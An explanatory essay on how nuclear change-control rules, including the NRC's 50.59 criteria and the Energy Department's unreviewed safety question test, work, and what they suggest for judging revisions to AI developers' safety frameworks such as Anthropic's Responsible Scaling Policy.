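# Change control in licensed safety-critical industries as a model for revising AI safety frameworks

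## What change control is and what it would mean for an AI safety framework

Change control is the set of rules that determines which changes a firm may make alone, which it must report, and which need approval before they take effect. Nuclear plants, aircraft makers, drug and medical device companies, and chemical plants all work under some version of it. A safety judgment is based on conditions at the time, but parts later wear out, suppliers close, and engineers find better ways to do the calculations. Change control is meant to keep the original judgment reliable without requiring the government to review every new valve.

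Suppose the operator of a US nuclear plant wants to replace a cooling pump with one of a different design. (Swapping in an identical pump is maintenance, which falls under a separate rule.) The operator first has to work out whether the new pump affects anything the plant's safety analysis relies on. If it does, the operator tests the change against eight criteria in the federal regulation *Changes, tests, and experiments* (10 CFR 50.59). If the change meets any of the eight, the operator needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, before making it.

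In May 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, rewrote a threshold in its safety policy. The threshold marks the level of ability at which a model could give serious help to people developing novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic explained in a single clause that the edit was meant to follow the threat of concern more closely. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the board to approve changes in consultation with an oversight trust that the company set up, and requires the company to publish the new text by the day it takes effect. No regulator has to agree, and the amendment clause sets no criteria for the new wording. The new threshold may well be better than the old one, but outsiders have no agreed test for judging whether it is.

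### Licenses, regulators and the approved safety basis

A regulator is a public body with legal power to permit, inspect and stop an activity. A license is the regulator's permission, with conditions attached. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1998), a proposal to amend 50.59, gives the best plain account of how regulators and licenses work together for reactors.

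A company that wants to run a reactor submits a final safety analysis report (FSAR). It describes the plant, sets the limits within which the plant must operate, and analyzes how the plant would respond to a list of postulated accidents. These analyses are deliberately pessimistic. Analysts typically assume that instruments err as far as they plausibly can and that the worst single equipment failure happens during the accident. NRC staff review the report, sometimes redo calculations such as radiation doses, and write down why they found each analysis acceptable. Their acceptance often rests on a condition, such as the applicant having used a computer code the agency had already approved.

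The limits that matter most for public safety, called technical specifications, become part of the license itself, and the operator cannot change them without the agency's consent. The technical specifications, the FSAR and its analyses make up the approved safety basis, which is the set of documents and analyses the regulator relied on when it judged the activity safe. Later changes must be judged against this safety basis, so the operator must keep the FSAR up to date. Comparing a change with an outdated description of the plant would prove very little.

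Prior approval is consent that a firm obtains before a change takes effect. For a reactor, this is a license amendment, which requires a formal application and review. Operators make considerable efforts to avoid needing one.

### The usual sequence of steps

Change control regimes differ considerably in their thresholds and in who approves changes, but the steps come in much the same order. The firm describes the change, screens it, evaluates it if necessary, and then files it, reports it or seeks approval. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the US nuclear industry's trade association, sets out the nuclear version in detail in its *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a later edition in its own guidance.

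The plant's engineers should be satisfied that the new pump is safe and will do its job before anyone applies 50.59. The rule then determines whether the regulator must review the change before it is made. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1997) calls it a "regulatory threshold", not a test of safety or acceptability. A safe change can therefore still need approval, and exemption from approval doesn't show that a change is safe.

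For the pump, the description would cover the performance assumed in the safety analysis, such as how much water the pump delivers and how soon after the start of an accident. Screening is the quick step. The engineer asks whether the new design affects a function relied on in the safety analysis, how operators control that function, or the calculation showing that it will work. If the answer is no, the change "screens out" and the operator keeps a record of that decision.

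If the new pump takes longer to reach full flow, the change does not screen out, and the operator has to evaluate it in writing against the eight criteria. Most of these concern whether accidents or equipment failures would become more likely, worse or different in kind. If the change meets none of the criteria, the operator may install the pump, but must keep the written evaluation and include a summary of it in a report filed with the NRC at least every 24 months. If the change meets any of them, the operator must apply for a license amendment and wait for approval before installing the pump.

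The operator assesses its own changes at every step before that application. The agency may first learn of a permitted change two years later, from a brief description. This is tolerable because the Code of Federal Regulations requires the operator to keep its records of changes to the plant until the license ends, so an inspector can return to a decision decades later and check whether the reasoning holds.

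### Two ways to get the threshold wrong

The rule dates from 1962 and was meant to let operators make changes as long as they preserved the level of safety recorded when the plant was licensed. Its effect depends on how large a change must be before the agency reviews it. In 1998, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission described two ways to get this threshold wrong. If it is too low, operators and agency staff spend their time reviewing inconsequential changes, and if it is too high, safety margins (the distance between expected conditions and the point where harm begins) can shrink without review, particularly when several small changes add up.

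There is some evidence of both rigidity and erosion. On rigidity, the Nuclear Energy Institute reported that operators had withdrawn some beneficial changes after finding that they would need a license amendment. The institute represents plant owners, who stood to gain from a looser rule, so its claim should be treated with some caution, though one would expect the same behavior from anyone facing a slow and costly application. The evidence of erosion comes from Millstone Unit 1 in Connecticut. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, it became clear in 1995 that the plant had been refueling in a way that its own safety analysis did not cover. That discovery led to questions about the whole arrangement under which operators approve their own changes.

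Change control can lead operators to give up on useful modifications, or it can let safety margins erode. The first mistake is probably easier to notice, because the operator's engineers remember the modification and a trade association can complain for them. An eroded margin causes no trouble until the plant needs it. We should therefore expect most complaints to be about excessive strictness, whichever mistake is more common.

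The history of the rule fits that expectation, at least loosely. The old text required approval if the probability or the consequences of an accident "may be increased", which, read literally, covers any increase. In 1999 the NRC changed this to "more than a minimal increase", and in July 2026 it proposed to go further. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) lists two amendments to 50.59 among the 17 main provisions of the proposed rule, which runs to more than 550 pages. One would let operators use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is minimal. The other would let operators change some of their methods of analysis without prior approval if they run an approved program for checking their models. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC's chairman expected the commission to review a final version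 around the turn of the year. The threshold is still disputed after more than sixty years, even with a single well-understood technology and an expert regulator, so there is little reason to expect an AI framework to get it right at the first attempt.

### Safety frameworks, and why they have to change

A safety framework is a frontier AI developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models ("frontier" means the most capable systems at the time). These frameworks usually rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's policy covers models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science education make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For models at that level, the company commits to maintaining protections at least as robust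 as its existing ones, including automated filters that block dangerous requests and controls against theft of the model.

Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary. However, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, says such documents served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

The policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Some of these changes were unavoidable, because Anthropic had early on made promises about measurements that nobody yet knew how to take. The first version mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin that would let tests catch a dangerous ability before a somewhat larger model acquired it. A year later Anthropic conceded that its techniques could not make such predictions with confidence. The third version, of February 2026, defined a threshold for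 automated AI research partly by whether AI would compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either doubling the rate of progress in AI abilities or doubling the productivity of researchers, which are very different, and the company corrected the text about five weeks later. A framework that forbade such corrections would bind the developer to a rule it could not follow or could not understand.

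Other edits are harder to classify. Anthropic's first version required evaluations every three months. In its review of the first year, the company reported that it had completed the latest round three days late and that the delay had produced better tests. The new version extended the interval to six months. The change could reflect a lesson that rushed testing is less reliable, or it could be a firm relaxing a deadline it had missed. The company's own explanation, even if sincere, cannot settle which, because a firm that only wanted to loosen its obligations would give the same one.

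Anthropic seems aware of the risk of erosion. Its policy now includes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals for improving safeguards, and the company says it will try not to make those goals less ambitious simply because it cannot reach them. That aim is sensible, but it covers only the roadmap, whose goals the company explicitly says are not hard commitments.

### Changes to systems, to methods and to promises

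The nuclear rules distinguish between changes to a physical system, to a method of analysis and to a promised program. A change to the pump is physical, and the main question is how it affects the likelihood and severity of accidents.

A change in how an operator analyzes a plant's safety can need approval even if the plant itself stays the same. In an example from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the design limit for pressure inside a reactor's containment building is 50 pounds per square inch, and the existing analysis predicts a peak of 45 in an accident. If the operator revises an element of the analysis and the prediction rises to 48, it may adopt the revision without approval, because the calculated margin shrinks from 5 pounds to 2 and leaves less room for later changes. If the prediction instead falls to 40, the operator needs prior approval. The building is no stronger, but the calculated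 margin has grown from 5 pounds to 10, and the operator could later use the extra 5 for physical changes that the old analysis would not have allowed. Approval isn't required if the difference between the old and new results is within the analysis's margin of error.

Promised programs, such as quality assurance, security and emergency planning, consist mainly of commitments about what people will do, like how they will check work or respond to an alarm. It would be hard to calculate how much a shorter training course adds to the frequency of accidents, and 50.59 does not apply where other regulations set more specific criteria, as they do for these programs. The test under those regulations is whether a change is a reduction in commitment, meaning that it makes the program weaker than the version the regulator accepted.

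An AI developer makes all these kinds of change. Retraining the filters that screen users' requests changes a system, and adopting new tests for whether a model has crossed a threshold changes a method. Revising the framework itself most resembles a change to a promised program, because the framework consists largely of commitments about which safeguards the company will apply at each level of ability, how often it will publish its risk assessment, and who will review that assessment. Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 is a clear example. According to GovAI, the first version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The 2026 policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following the industry-wide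 recommendations unilaterally. It argues that the world may be less safe if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue. Whether or not that is right, it is an argument for making a different promise, and one can compare the old promise with the new one without calculating any probabilities.

Thresholds fit the comparison less neatly because they also work like a method of analysis. Part of Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of the human cost. If the company changed that factor from five to two, every safeguard would remain in place and the wording of every promise would stay the same, but the models would have to become cheaper before the stronger measures were required. As when the containment calculation drops from 45 to 40, the change would create room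 on paper that could be used later. A test that covered only weaker promises could miss this, so a test for framework revisions would also need some of the nuclear rule's safeguards against convenient changes in method.

The nuclear rules also measure a weakened program against a fixed baseline, the version that a regulator accepted. Anthropic's framework has no such baseline, because no regulator accepted any of its nine versions. If the developer's own previous text were the baseline instead, a developer that revises its policy several times a year could change it substantially through a series of revisions, each minor compared with the version before it.

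## The approved safety basis and the Energy Department's test for departing from it

A change test needs a baseline that the firm cannot rewrite whenever it likes. Otherwise the firm could make any change pass by first editing the baseline to match it.

The baseline must also stay accurate even though plants change all the time. Under the nuclear rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, each periodic update of the FSAR incorporates the completed changes and becomes the baseline for the next ones.

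Other industries use different documents for the same purpose.

| Activity | Baseline | Who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power plant | FSAR and technical specifications | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Energy Department nuclear facility | Documented safety analysis and the controls derived from it | Department of Energy |
| Aircraft | Type certificate (the approval of the design) and its certification basis, the safety rules the design had to meet | Federal Aviation Administration |
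| Medical device or drug | The device as cleared or approved; the drug's approved application, including how the maker produces it | Food and Drug Administration |
| Chemical plant | Process safety information: the hazards of the chemicals, the limits of the process, and the equipment | No regulator; the employer compiles it |

The chemical plant is the exception because its managers compare changes with a file that the company wrote for itself. An error in the file can therefore pass into every later review without an outsider having had a chance to catch it. A regulator's acceptance reduces that risk at the start but does much less to keep the file accurate afterwards.

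### Millstone Unit 1

Operators shut a reactor down every year or two to replace part of its fuel. Used fuel keeps giving off heat, so they store it in a deep pool of water with its own cooling system. The safety analysis for Millstone Unit 1 was based on operators moving about a third of the core into the pool during an ordinary refueling, but they had been moving all of it. This put more heat into the pool than was covered by the cooling calculation the NRC had relied on.

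The pool may well have been able to handle the heat, but nobody had shown this in the documents supporting the license. Anyone who used the FSAR to judge a later change to the cooling system would have assumed the wrong amount of heat. The NRC fined the operator and barred the site's three reactors from restarting without its consent, and Unit 1 never ran again.

In 1995 the NRC also reassessed how operators were using 50.59. Its staff found places where the wording was unclear or where the industry read it differently from the agency, and those differences had already led to disputes over inspection findings. The staff published proposed guidance in May 1997, which met strong opposition. They concluded that only a new rule could resolve some of the disagreements, and the NRC proposed one in 1998.

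However, a clearer threshold might not have caught the refueling practice. A change test applies only to changes that someone submits for review, and people who have done a job the same way for years may not see their practice as a change. The Department of Energy's version of the test is useful here because it includes a procedure for when the baseline turns out to be wrong.

### Who writes the analysis and who approves it

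The Department of Energy owns or leases nuclear sites across the United States, where its contractors carry out research, make and dismantle nuclear materials, and run test reactors. The NRC does not license most of this work. The department regulates it under a rule last revised in *Nuclear Safety Management* (2020). The department is therefore both its contractors' customer and their safety regulator, and it has its own reasons for wanting the work to continue.

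The contractor writes a documented safety analysis, which describes the facility and the work, identifies what could go wrong, and derives the controls that protect workers, the public and the environment. The department reviews the analysis and records its reasons for approving it. These duties apply to facilities in the department's top three hazard categories, which depend on how much radioactive material a facility holds and the harm a release could cause.

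The most important limits, called technical safety requirements, work like a power plant's technical specifications. The contractor needs the department's approval for any change to them, however small, so it uses the test only for other changes.

### From the approved procedure to the annual summary

The contractor must first write a procedure for running the test and have the department approve it. Changes to the procedure also need approval, unless they affect only wording or format. Under the Department of Energy's *Implementation Guide for Use in Addressing Unreviewed Safety Question Requirements* (2022), for example, a contractor may update the title of the office responsible for a task without approval. But if the new title reflects a significant change in who does what or who reports to whom, the edit is substantive and the department must approve it.

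The procedure applies when a contractor proposes to change the facility or its procedures as the safety analysis describes them, or to run a test that the analysis does not describe. It can apply even when the change is to equipment the analysis does not name. In one of the guide's examples, workers reroute a drinking-water pipe over the control center for safety motors. The analysis may never have mentioned the pipe, but a leak could now disable the motors.

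Ordinary maintenance is exempt from the test, as at power plants, but a maintenance job can turn into a change partway through. For example, plugging some of a heat exchanger's tubes during a repair reduces its capacity, so workers have to put the plugging through the test unless the safety analysis already allows for that reduction.

The contractor can then screen the proposal, an optional step that mostly involves reading it alongside the safety analysis. It can also skip the full test for categories of change that the department has agreed in advance cannot raise a safety question, such as work confined to offices.

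The department's rules generally let contractors scale their effort to the hazard, but they expressly forbid this for the change test. A contractor at a small facility has to answer the same questions as one at a large facility.

If a proposal survives screening, a qualified employee answers six questions in writing. Four concern whether the change could increase the probability or the consequences of any accident, or any malfunction of equipment important to safety, that the safety analysis already covers. The other two concern whether the change could create the possibility of an accident or equipment malfunction of a different type from any in the analysis. If any answer is "yes", the change is an unreviewed safety question, meaning that it falls outside what the department has already reviewed, and the contractor must obtain approval before going ahead.

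The contractor answers all six questions itself. According to the guide, a second qualified person who did not help prepare the proposal should check the answers, though that person may work in the same part of the organization. Because the answers usually rest on engineering judgment rather than experimental data, the written reasoning should be complete enough for another qualified reviewer to reach the same conclusion.

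As at power plants, the test settles only who may approve a change, not whether the change is safe.

Each year the contractor sends the department a summary of its determinations, along with the current safety analysis. The summary need not include changes that the contractor screened out or placed in an exempt category. The contractor must keep records of those decisions, and the guide advises keeping them for the facility's operating life and through decommissioning, but the department must seek them out. A bad screening decision is therefore harder for the department to spot than a bad answer to one of the six questions. The guide acknowledges this danger and advises specific training for screeners.

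### What the department dropped in 2020

Contractors used to submit the updated safety analysis each year for the department's approval (Department of Energy, 2011). Since November 2020 they have only had to provide it, without needing approval. Commenters on the revision worried that the department would find it harder to supervise changes, and that much more would depend on the contractor's own test and on the department's ability to assess changes in combination.

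The Department of Energy agreed that the test would matter more and said this was intentional. It wanted to approve significant changes when contractors proposed them instead of reapproving the whole document every year, and it kept the power to review the analysis at any time. This is a reasonable use of reviewers' time if contractors classify their changes correctly. But the annual approval also gave the department a second chance to notice changes that contractors had wrongly approved themselves, and it now gets that chance only if it decides to review the analysis.

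The same revision removed a criterion that had required contractors to get approval for any change that reduced a "margin of safety". Commenters pointed out that the NRC had added other criteria when it dropped similar wording for power reactors. The department replied that the margin criterion was vague and did not catch changes that the test's other criteria missed, and that the NRC's process for facilities other than reactors also lacked the added criteria. The reply gave no figures. If the department is right about the overlap, little was lost, because contractors had been spending effort on a criterion that never changed the outcome.

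### Whether risk could increase at all

The department defines an unreviewed safety question partly as a situation in which the probability or consequences of an accident "could be increased". The definition sets no minimum, so a change that causes even a very slight increase needs approval. A change also needs approval if the contractor cannot rule out an increase. The NRC dropped similar wording from 50.59 in 1999 because it considered it too strict.

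Under the strict test, a contractor can't offset an increase in risk with a new safeguard and then approve both on its own. Suppose a new process would raise the chance of a fire, and the contractor plans to install an extra suppression system to bring it back down. If the safety analysis would have to rely on the new system, the answer is still "yes". The Department of Energy explains that the contractor must consider the change without the added protection, because the department wants to check that the protection is adequate and that the documents describe it properly.

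In practice the test is looser than the wording of the rule. The guide tells contractors to look for a "discernible increase", and most of the safety analyses they work from describe risk in broad categories. An accident might be "unlikely" or "extremely unlikely", with "low" or "moderate" consequences. A change that moves an accident up a category counts as a discernible increase. So does an increase that is obvious to an engineer even if the category stays the same, as when a contractor exposes a safety device to harsher conditions than its makers qualified it for. Replacing the device with a newer model does not normally require a detailed calculation of whether the new one has a slightly higher failure rate.

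The guide compares this to the NRC's allowance for minimal increases, so the two tests are probably closer in practice than in wording. The guide is advisory and cannot amend the rule. But the department also approves each contractor's procedure, and a contractor that writes the "discernible" standard into its procedure can expect approval.

Under this reading, a more precise safety analysis makes for a stricter test. When the analysis gives numbers, contractors compare the new result with the number in the document, because that is the risk the department approved. If it gives only a category, risk can increase somewhat within that category before anyone has to call the increase discernible. Contractors may therefore have some incentive to keep the analysis coarse. The department limits this incentive by approving the method of analysis, or by requiring contractors to use one from its own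 list, but doesn't remove it altogether.

### When the baseline itself is wrong

Sometimes the contractor has changed nothing but discovers that the safety analysis is wrong. The department calls this a "potential inadequacy of the safety analysis". An engineer might find equipment that does not match its description, an incident might unfold in a way the analysis did not cover, or somebody might notice a mistake in a calculation.

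The contractor can act before proving that the analysis is inadequate. The guide allows up to seven calendar days to check whether the concern is credible, and none if the problem is obvious. It states that declaring a potential inadequacy should not count as a judgment against the contractor, although failing to evaluate one properly might. This is sensible because engineers who expect blame for reporting mismatches will tend to stop looking for them.

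Once the contractor declares the problem, the rule requires it to put the facility in a safe condition, notify the department, determine whether the situation is an unreviewed safety question, and submit an evaluation of the facility's safety before lifting any restrictions. The guide allows up to seven days for the determination. If the answer is yes, it allows up to 30 days for the evaluation, unless the facility is already in a mode where the problem poses no hazard.

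The guide mentions a safety analysis that lists three pumps at a facility that has two. It does not work through the example, but its instructions are detailed enough for a reader to do so. Suppose the pumps circulate cooling water, and the analysis relies on having three so that two will still run if one fails.

An engineer counts the pumps. The count leaves nothing to investigate, so the contractor immediately declares a potential inadequacy and stops any work that might need more cooling than a single pump could supply. It reports the finding and the restrictions to the department in writing. It does not need approval for the restrictions, though the department can order others.

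The engineers then answer the six questions as if someone had proposed removing the third pump. The guide lists a loss of redundancy among the ways a change can make safety equipment less reliable. A single failure would now leave the facility with fewer than two working pumps, so a malfunction of the cooling system is more likely than the analysis assumed, and the answer to the question about malfunctions is "yes".

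The contractor now has to explain why the facility is safe under the restrictions and how it will make the facility and the analysis agree again. It could install a third pump, or redo the analysis to show that two are enough. Either way, the department must approve the evaluation before the contractor lifts the restrictions. If the contractor just changed "three" to "two" in the document, the description would be accurate, but the contractor would have removed a safeguard from the baseline without review.

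If the new pump will take four months to arrive and there is a strong need to keep operating, the contractor can ask the department to approve a "justification for continued operation". This temporary permission depends on substitute safeguards, perhaps a portable pump on standby, and ends at a defined point. The guide advises against letting one run beyond 12 months. It also rules out using one for planned work or to retry a change the department has refused.

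If the analysis had mentioned the third pump but not relied on it, the six answers might all be "no". In that case, the contractor could have approved the two-pump arrangement on its own from the start. It would still have to submit its evaluation before lifting restrictions, but would not have to wait for approval.

The department treats better methods of analysis separately. If a contractor adopts a new method and the calculated risk rises, that alone is not a potential inadequacy. It becomes one if the new work suggests that the existing analysis was not cautious enough. The department presumably wants to avoid penalizing contractors for improving their calculations, but the line is hard to draw because a better method would often show a higher risk if the existing analysis were inadequate.

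### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The nuclear safety rule has survived a period of heavy deregulation. In May 2026 the department proposed expiry dates for many of its regulations, but not for this one. The Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026) explains that the rule underlies the federal scheme of financial protection for nuclear accidents, and that an expiry date might unsettle the market. The rule's policy appendix, the department's *General Statement of Safety Basis Policy*, was still in the code in early August 2026.

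The guides, orders and standards under the rule have been less stable. In February 2026 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the department's defense sites, still listed the 2022 guide as the latest version, but it also listed a new order on nuclear safety bases that had no date yet. The Department of Energy's *DOE-STD-1271-2025* (2025) had already introduced a separate standard for facilities authorized by its Office of Nuclear Energy, including test reactors, intended to make their design and operation more efficient.

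In August 2026 the Department of Energy's *Facility Safety* (2026) replaced a 2012 order that the guide cites. According to ExchangeMonitor's *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs* (2026), the department revised or canceled about 58 directives in the first phase of a wider program. Contractors can therefore rely on the phrase "could be increased" more safely than on the guide's reading of it.

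Outsiders may not always learn of such changes. Common Dreams' *'Making America Unsafe Again'* relays an NPR report that the administration had rewritten a set of nuclear safety directives and shared them with the companies they govern, but not with the public. Common Dreams is openly hostile to the policy, but the reporting is NPR's.

The department had faced a smaller version of this problem before. Its rule sorts facilities into hazard categories using a 1997 standard. In 2018 it proposed also allowing any "successor document" (Department of Energy, 2018). Commenters objected that the department could then change the sorting method without public comment by issuing a new standard. In 2020 the department dropped the phrase and committed to changing the method only through formal rulemaking.

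## The nuclear power test: eight criteria for changes without a license amendment

Until 1999, nuclear power plants worked under almost the same test that the Energy Department's contractors use now, with an extra condition for changes that reduced a "margin of safety". The NRC then loosened the conditions on accidents and malfunctions, split them into six criteria, and replaced the margin condition with two new criteria. In July 2026 it proposed giving operators new ways to satisfy three of the eight criteria.

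### Which changes count

Section 50.59 applies to every holder of a reactor operating license, including holders for research reactors and for permanently closed plants, which may still have used fuel in their pools. It covers changes to the plant and procedures described in the FSAR, and tests that would run equipment outside the conditions described there.

The screening questions for the cooling pump come from the definition of a "change" in the Code of Federal Regulations. The definition in the 1998 draft was broader, and commenters complained that operators would have to evaluate even trivial additions. The NRC explained in the preamble to its 1999 amendment that the new wording lets operators skip the evaluation for changes that could never meet any of the criteria.

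The definition is still fairly broad. An FSAR might state how much water a pump delivers without mentioning its bearings, but the operator has to consider new bearings because they could affect the flow. Taking a pump out of service for maintenance isn't a change, but leaving it out for a long time has much the same effect as removing it.

The eight criteria also apply to changes that the NRC prompted. For example, the NRC requires plants to be able to cope with a total loss of AC power. If an operator meets this requirement by connecting a new diesel generator to the plant's safety circuits, it must still consider whether the connection makes those circuits more likely to fail.

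Operators sometimes want to evaluate several related changes together. The NRC was wary of this because an improvement in one change could offset a deterioration in another, making the whole package seem not to need approval. The agency left most of the details to later guidance.

Engineers sometimes discover that the plant does not match the FSAR, when it is too late to get approval beforehand. One commenter wanted the rule to exclude these cases, but the NRC declined to change the wording. It treats the correction of the FSAR as the proposed change, so the operator must get any required approval before closing the problem.

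An operator may also install and test new equipment while waiting for permission to use it, as long as the installation and testing do not themselves need approval. If the NRC then refuses permission, the operator bears the cost.

### Why the NRC accepted minimal increases

According to the 1999 preamble, reading the old phrase "may be increased" strictly had burdened the industry considerably "with no clear safety benefits".

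The NRC's main argument was that a very small increase in risk could not have changed the decision to license a plant, so there was little reason to review it. When they licensed the plants, its reviewers had relied on broad classes of accidents, such as those likely to happen more than once and those not expected in the life of the plant. They had generally assumed equipment failures to see whether the design could withstand them, without estimating how often such failures would happen. The dose limits were also conservative. The argument is good for any single change but weaker for a long series of them.

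Under the NRC's limits, a minimal increase must also stay well below a "significant" one, the level at which the NRC must complete any hearing on a license amendment before issuing it. The plant must also continue to meet regulatory limits and the engineering standards its operator has committed to.

Most critics wanted more freedom or more precision. Some commenters found "minimal" too vague and asked for numbers. Others thought operators should need approval only when they reached the actual regulatory limits. A few considered the revision unnecessary because the industry's guidelines already explained how to apply the old rule.

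We should not read much into the direction of these complaints. Of the 60 commenters, 35 were utilities with power reactors and only six were individuals. Most of the others were suppliers, law firms and industry groups. Few people who live near reactors write to the NRC about the meaning of "minimal", and they would probably have had different concerns.

### More frequent accidents and failures

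The first criterion covers changes that would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident in the FSAR. Suppose an operator corrects an error in its calculation of metal fatigue in the reactor's cooling pipes, and the new result exceeds the accepted limit. The operator could ask to keep the pipes and use a more lenient limit. It would need approval because the pipes would then be more likely to crack and break than the original analysis assumed.

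Operators may rely on engineering judgment instead of calculating an accident's frequency. An increase in frequency counts as more than minimal only if it is discernible and they can attribute it to the change. A change that moves an accident into a more frequent class always needs approval. Because the classes are broad, a change that keeps an accident in the same class may still need approval.

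Under the second criterion, a change needs approval if it would cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction. Adding a drain line with proper isolation valves normally wouldn't need approval, nor would replacing one type of valve with another that meets the same requirements. But if an operator connects two redundant cooling systems without isolating them properly, a single fault could disable both. Changes need approval if they undo a commitment to redundancy or push the stress in a pipe above the engineering code's limit.

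The NRC used "likelihood" instead of "probability" in this criterion to make clear that it did not expect calculations. For operators that do calculate, the Nuclear Energy Institute's guidelines set the limit for a minimal increase at a doubling of the likelihood of malfunction. Estimates of how often a particular valve fails are often uncertain by at least that much, so a doubling can reasonably count as minimal.

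### Working out a minimal dose

The third and fourth criteria cover changes that would more than minimally increase the consequences of an accident or of an equipment malfunction, such as the failure of a tank holding radioactive waste. "Consequences" here means radiation doses to the public and to plant workers.

The NRC's numerical rule here is that a change may raise the calculated dose by no more than 10 percent of the gap between its current value and the regulatory limit. For some accidents, the NRC's review manual also sets a guideline below that limit, which the new dose must not exceed.

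Suppose an operator calculates that if workers damaged used fuel while moving it, a person at the edge of the plant's exclusion area would receive 50 rem (a unit of radiation dose) to the thyroid. The limit is 300 rem, so the gap is 250 rem and the largest increase that counts as minimal is a tenth of that, 25 rem. The operator wants to make a change that would raise the calculated dose to 70 rem. The increase is 20 rem and the new dose is below the 75 rem guideline for this accident, so the change doesn't need approval under either of the dose criteria.

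This is the first of four examples that the NRC worked through:

| Accident | Dose before (rem) | Dose after (rem) | Limit (rem) | Largest minimal increase (rem) | Approval needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to fuel during handling, dose to the public | 50 | 70 | 300 | 25 | No |
| Rupture of a steam generator tube, dose to the public | 25 | 29 | 300 | 27.5 | No |
| Damage to fuel during handling, dose to the public | 25 | 65 | 300 | 27.5 | Yes |
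| Loss of reactor coolant, dose to control room staff | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 0.1 | Yes |

The operator that goes from 25 to 65 rem needs approval, while the one that goes from 50 to 70 does not. The second ends up with the higher dose, but the rule limits the size of each increase. The first operator could have reached 65 rem without approval in two separate increases of 20 rem. The permitted increase shrinks as a plant approaches the limit, which is why control room staff can receive only another 0.1 rem before the NRC has to review the change.

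Some plants already had calculated doses above the guideline when the NRC licensed them, and their operators can increase those doses only very slightly without NRC approval. The NRC treats differences of about 0.1 rem as calculation error, so a calculated dose of 77 rem could rise to 77.1 without approval but not to 77.2.

Some commenters noticed that, oddly, making a plant safer lowers the dose it can later reach without a license amendment. An operator with a calculated dose of 50 rem can go up to 75. If it first reduces the dose to 25, it can then go up only to 52.5. The NRC kept the current dose as the baseline anyway. This seems right to me, since operators could otherwise use past improvements to justify later increases without review, but it slightly discourages improvements that an operator might want to reverse.

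### New types of accident

The fifth criterion requires approval for a change that would make possible a type of accident not covered in the FSAR. The accident has to be credible, so one that would require several independent failures does not count. A new cause of an accident that the FSAR already covers does not count either, although it might make that accident more frequent and so meet the first criterion. If an operator wanted to run a hydrogen pipe through a room where the FSAR had never considered an explosion, and a single leak could cause one, the operator would probably need approval.

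Under the sixth criterion, a change needs prior approval if it could make safety equipment malfunction with a different result from any in the FSAR. The old rule instead covered malfunctions of a different type, which could include a new way for a part to fail even if the effect on the plant was familiar. Suppose an operator fits two backup pumps with new digital controls that run the same software. In the FSAR analysis, one pump keeps working if the other fails, but a software fault could now stop both at once. The fault might be very unlikely, but the FSAR has no analysis of losing both pumps.

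Neither criterion allows for a minimal increase. But the NRC relaxed them by requiring approval only if a change "would" create the new possibility, where the old rule said "may". Operators therefore do not have to prove that a new type of accident is impossible.

### Limits that protect the barriers

The old margin condition had caused arguments for years because the rule did not define "margin of safety" or the technical documents in which operators were supposed to find it. Plants have margins almost everywhere, from allowances for inaccurate instruments to spare pumps, and the NRC did not want to review every reduction in them.

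The NRC considered requiring approval for changes to any input behind the technical specifications, which would have given many figures in the FSAR nearly the same status as the license itself. It also considered dropping the condition and relying on the other six criteria, which many commenters favored, but doubted that operators would all apply those criteria in the same way. It chose to protect the limits a plant has to meet and the methods operators use to show that it meets them.

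The seventh criterion covers the numerical limits for each barrier that keeps radioactive material from escaping a reactor: the metal cladding around the fuel, the walls of the reactor cooling system, and the containment building. The FSAR gives these limits, such as the highest pressure the containment building should have to withstand. An operator needs approval for any change that would exceed or alter a limit, however slightly. Even making a limit stricter requires approval, because the NRC regards it as a fundamental change to the design.

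Below those limits, operators have considerable freedom. In one of the NRC's examples, the FSAR states that emergency pumps will deliver 700 gallons of water per minute. Tests show that the pumps can now deliver only 500. The operator repeats its safety analysis using the same method and finds that 500 is enough to protect all the barriers. It may then leave the pumps as they are and change the figure in the FSAR to 500.

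The plant has lost more than a quarter of its emergency flow, but the change does not require NRC approval. The NRC reasoned that its original judgment depended on the barriers staying within their limits, which they still would. This fits the rule's purpose, but it relies heavily on the operator's new calculation.

### Changing the calculation

The eighth criterion therefore protects the method of calculation, to stop operators from creating room on paper and using it later for physical changes.

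Under the rule, an operator needs approval for a "departure" from a method described in the FSAR and used in the plant's safety analyses or to establish its design requirements. Changing part of a method is a departure unless the new results are conservative or essentially the same, and so is switching to a different method unless the NRC has already approved that method for the same use. A conservative result is one closer to the limit, as when the pressure rose from 45 to 48 pounds in the earlier containment example.

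Suppose an operator is calculating how an earthquake would affect its plant's pipes. The result depends partly on damping, the rate at which vibrations die away. The FSAR uses a damping value of 0.5 percent, and the operator wants to use 2 percent. The operator needs approval because the change would lower the calculated stress without strengthening the pipes.

Now suppose the NRC has approved another method that uses 2 percent damping together with several other assumptions. The operator may switch to that method without asking the NRC, but only if it adopts all the assumptions, not just the favorable damping value. Similarly, an AI developer that borrowed another company's test for dangerous abilities could reasonably adopt the test's pass mark and testing conditions as well.

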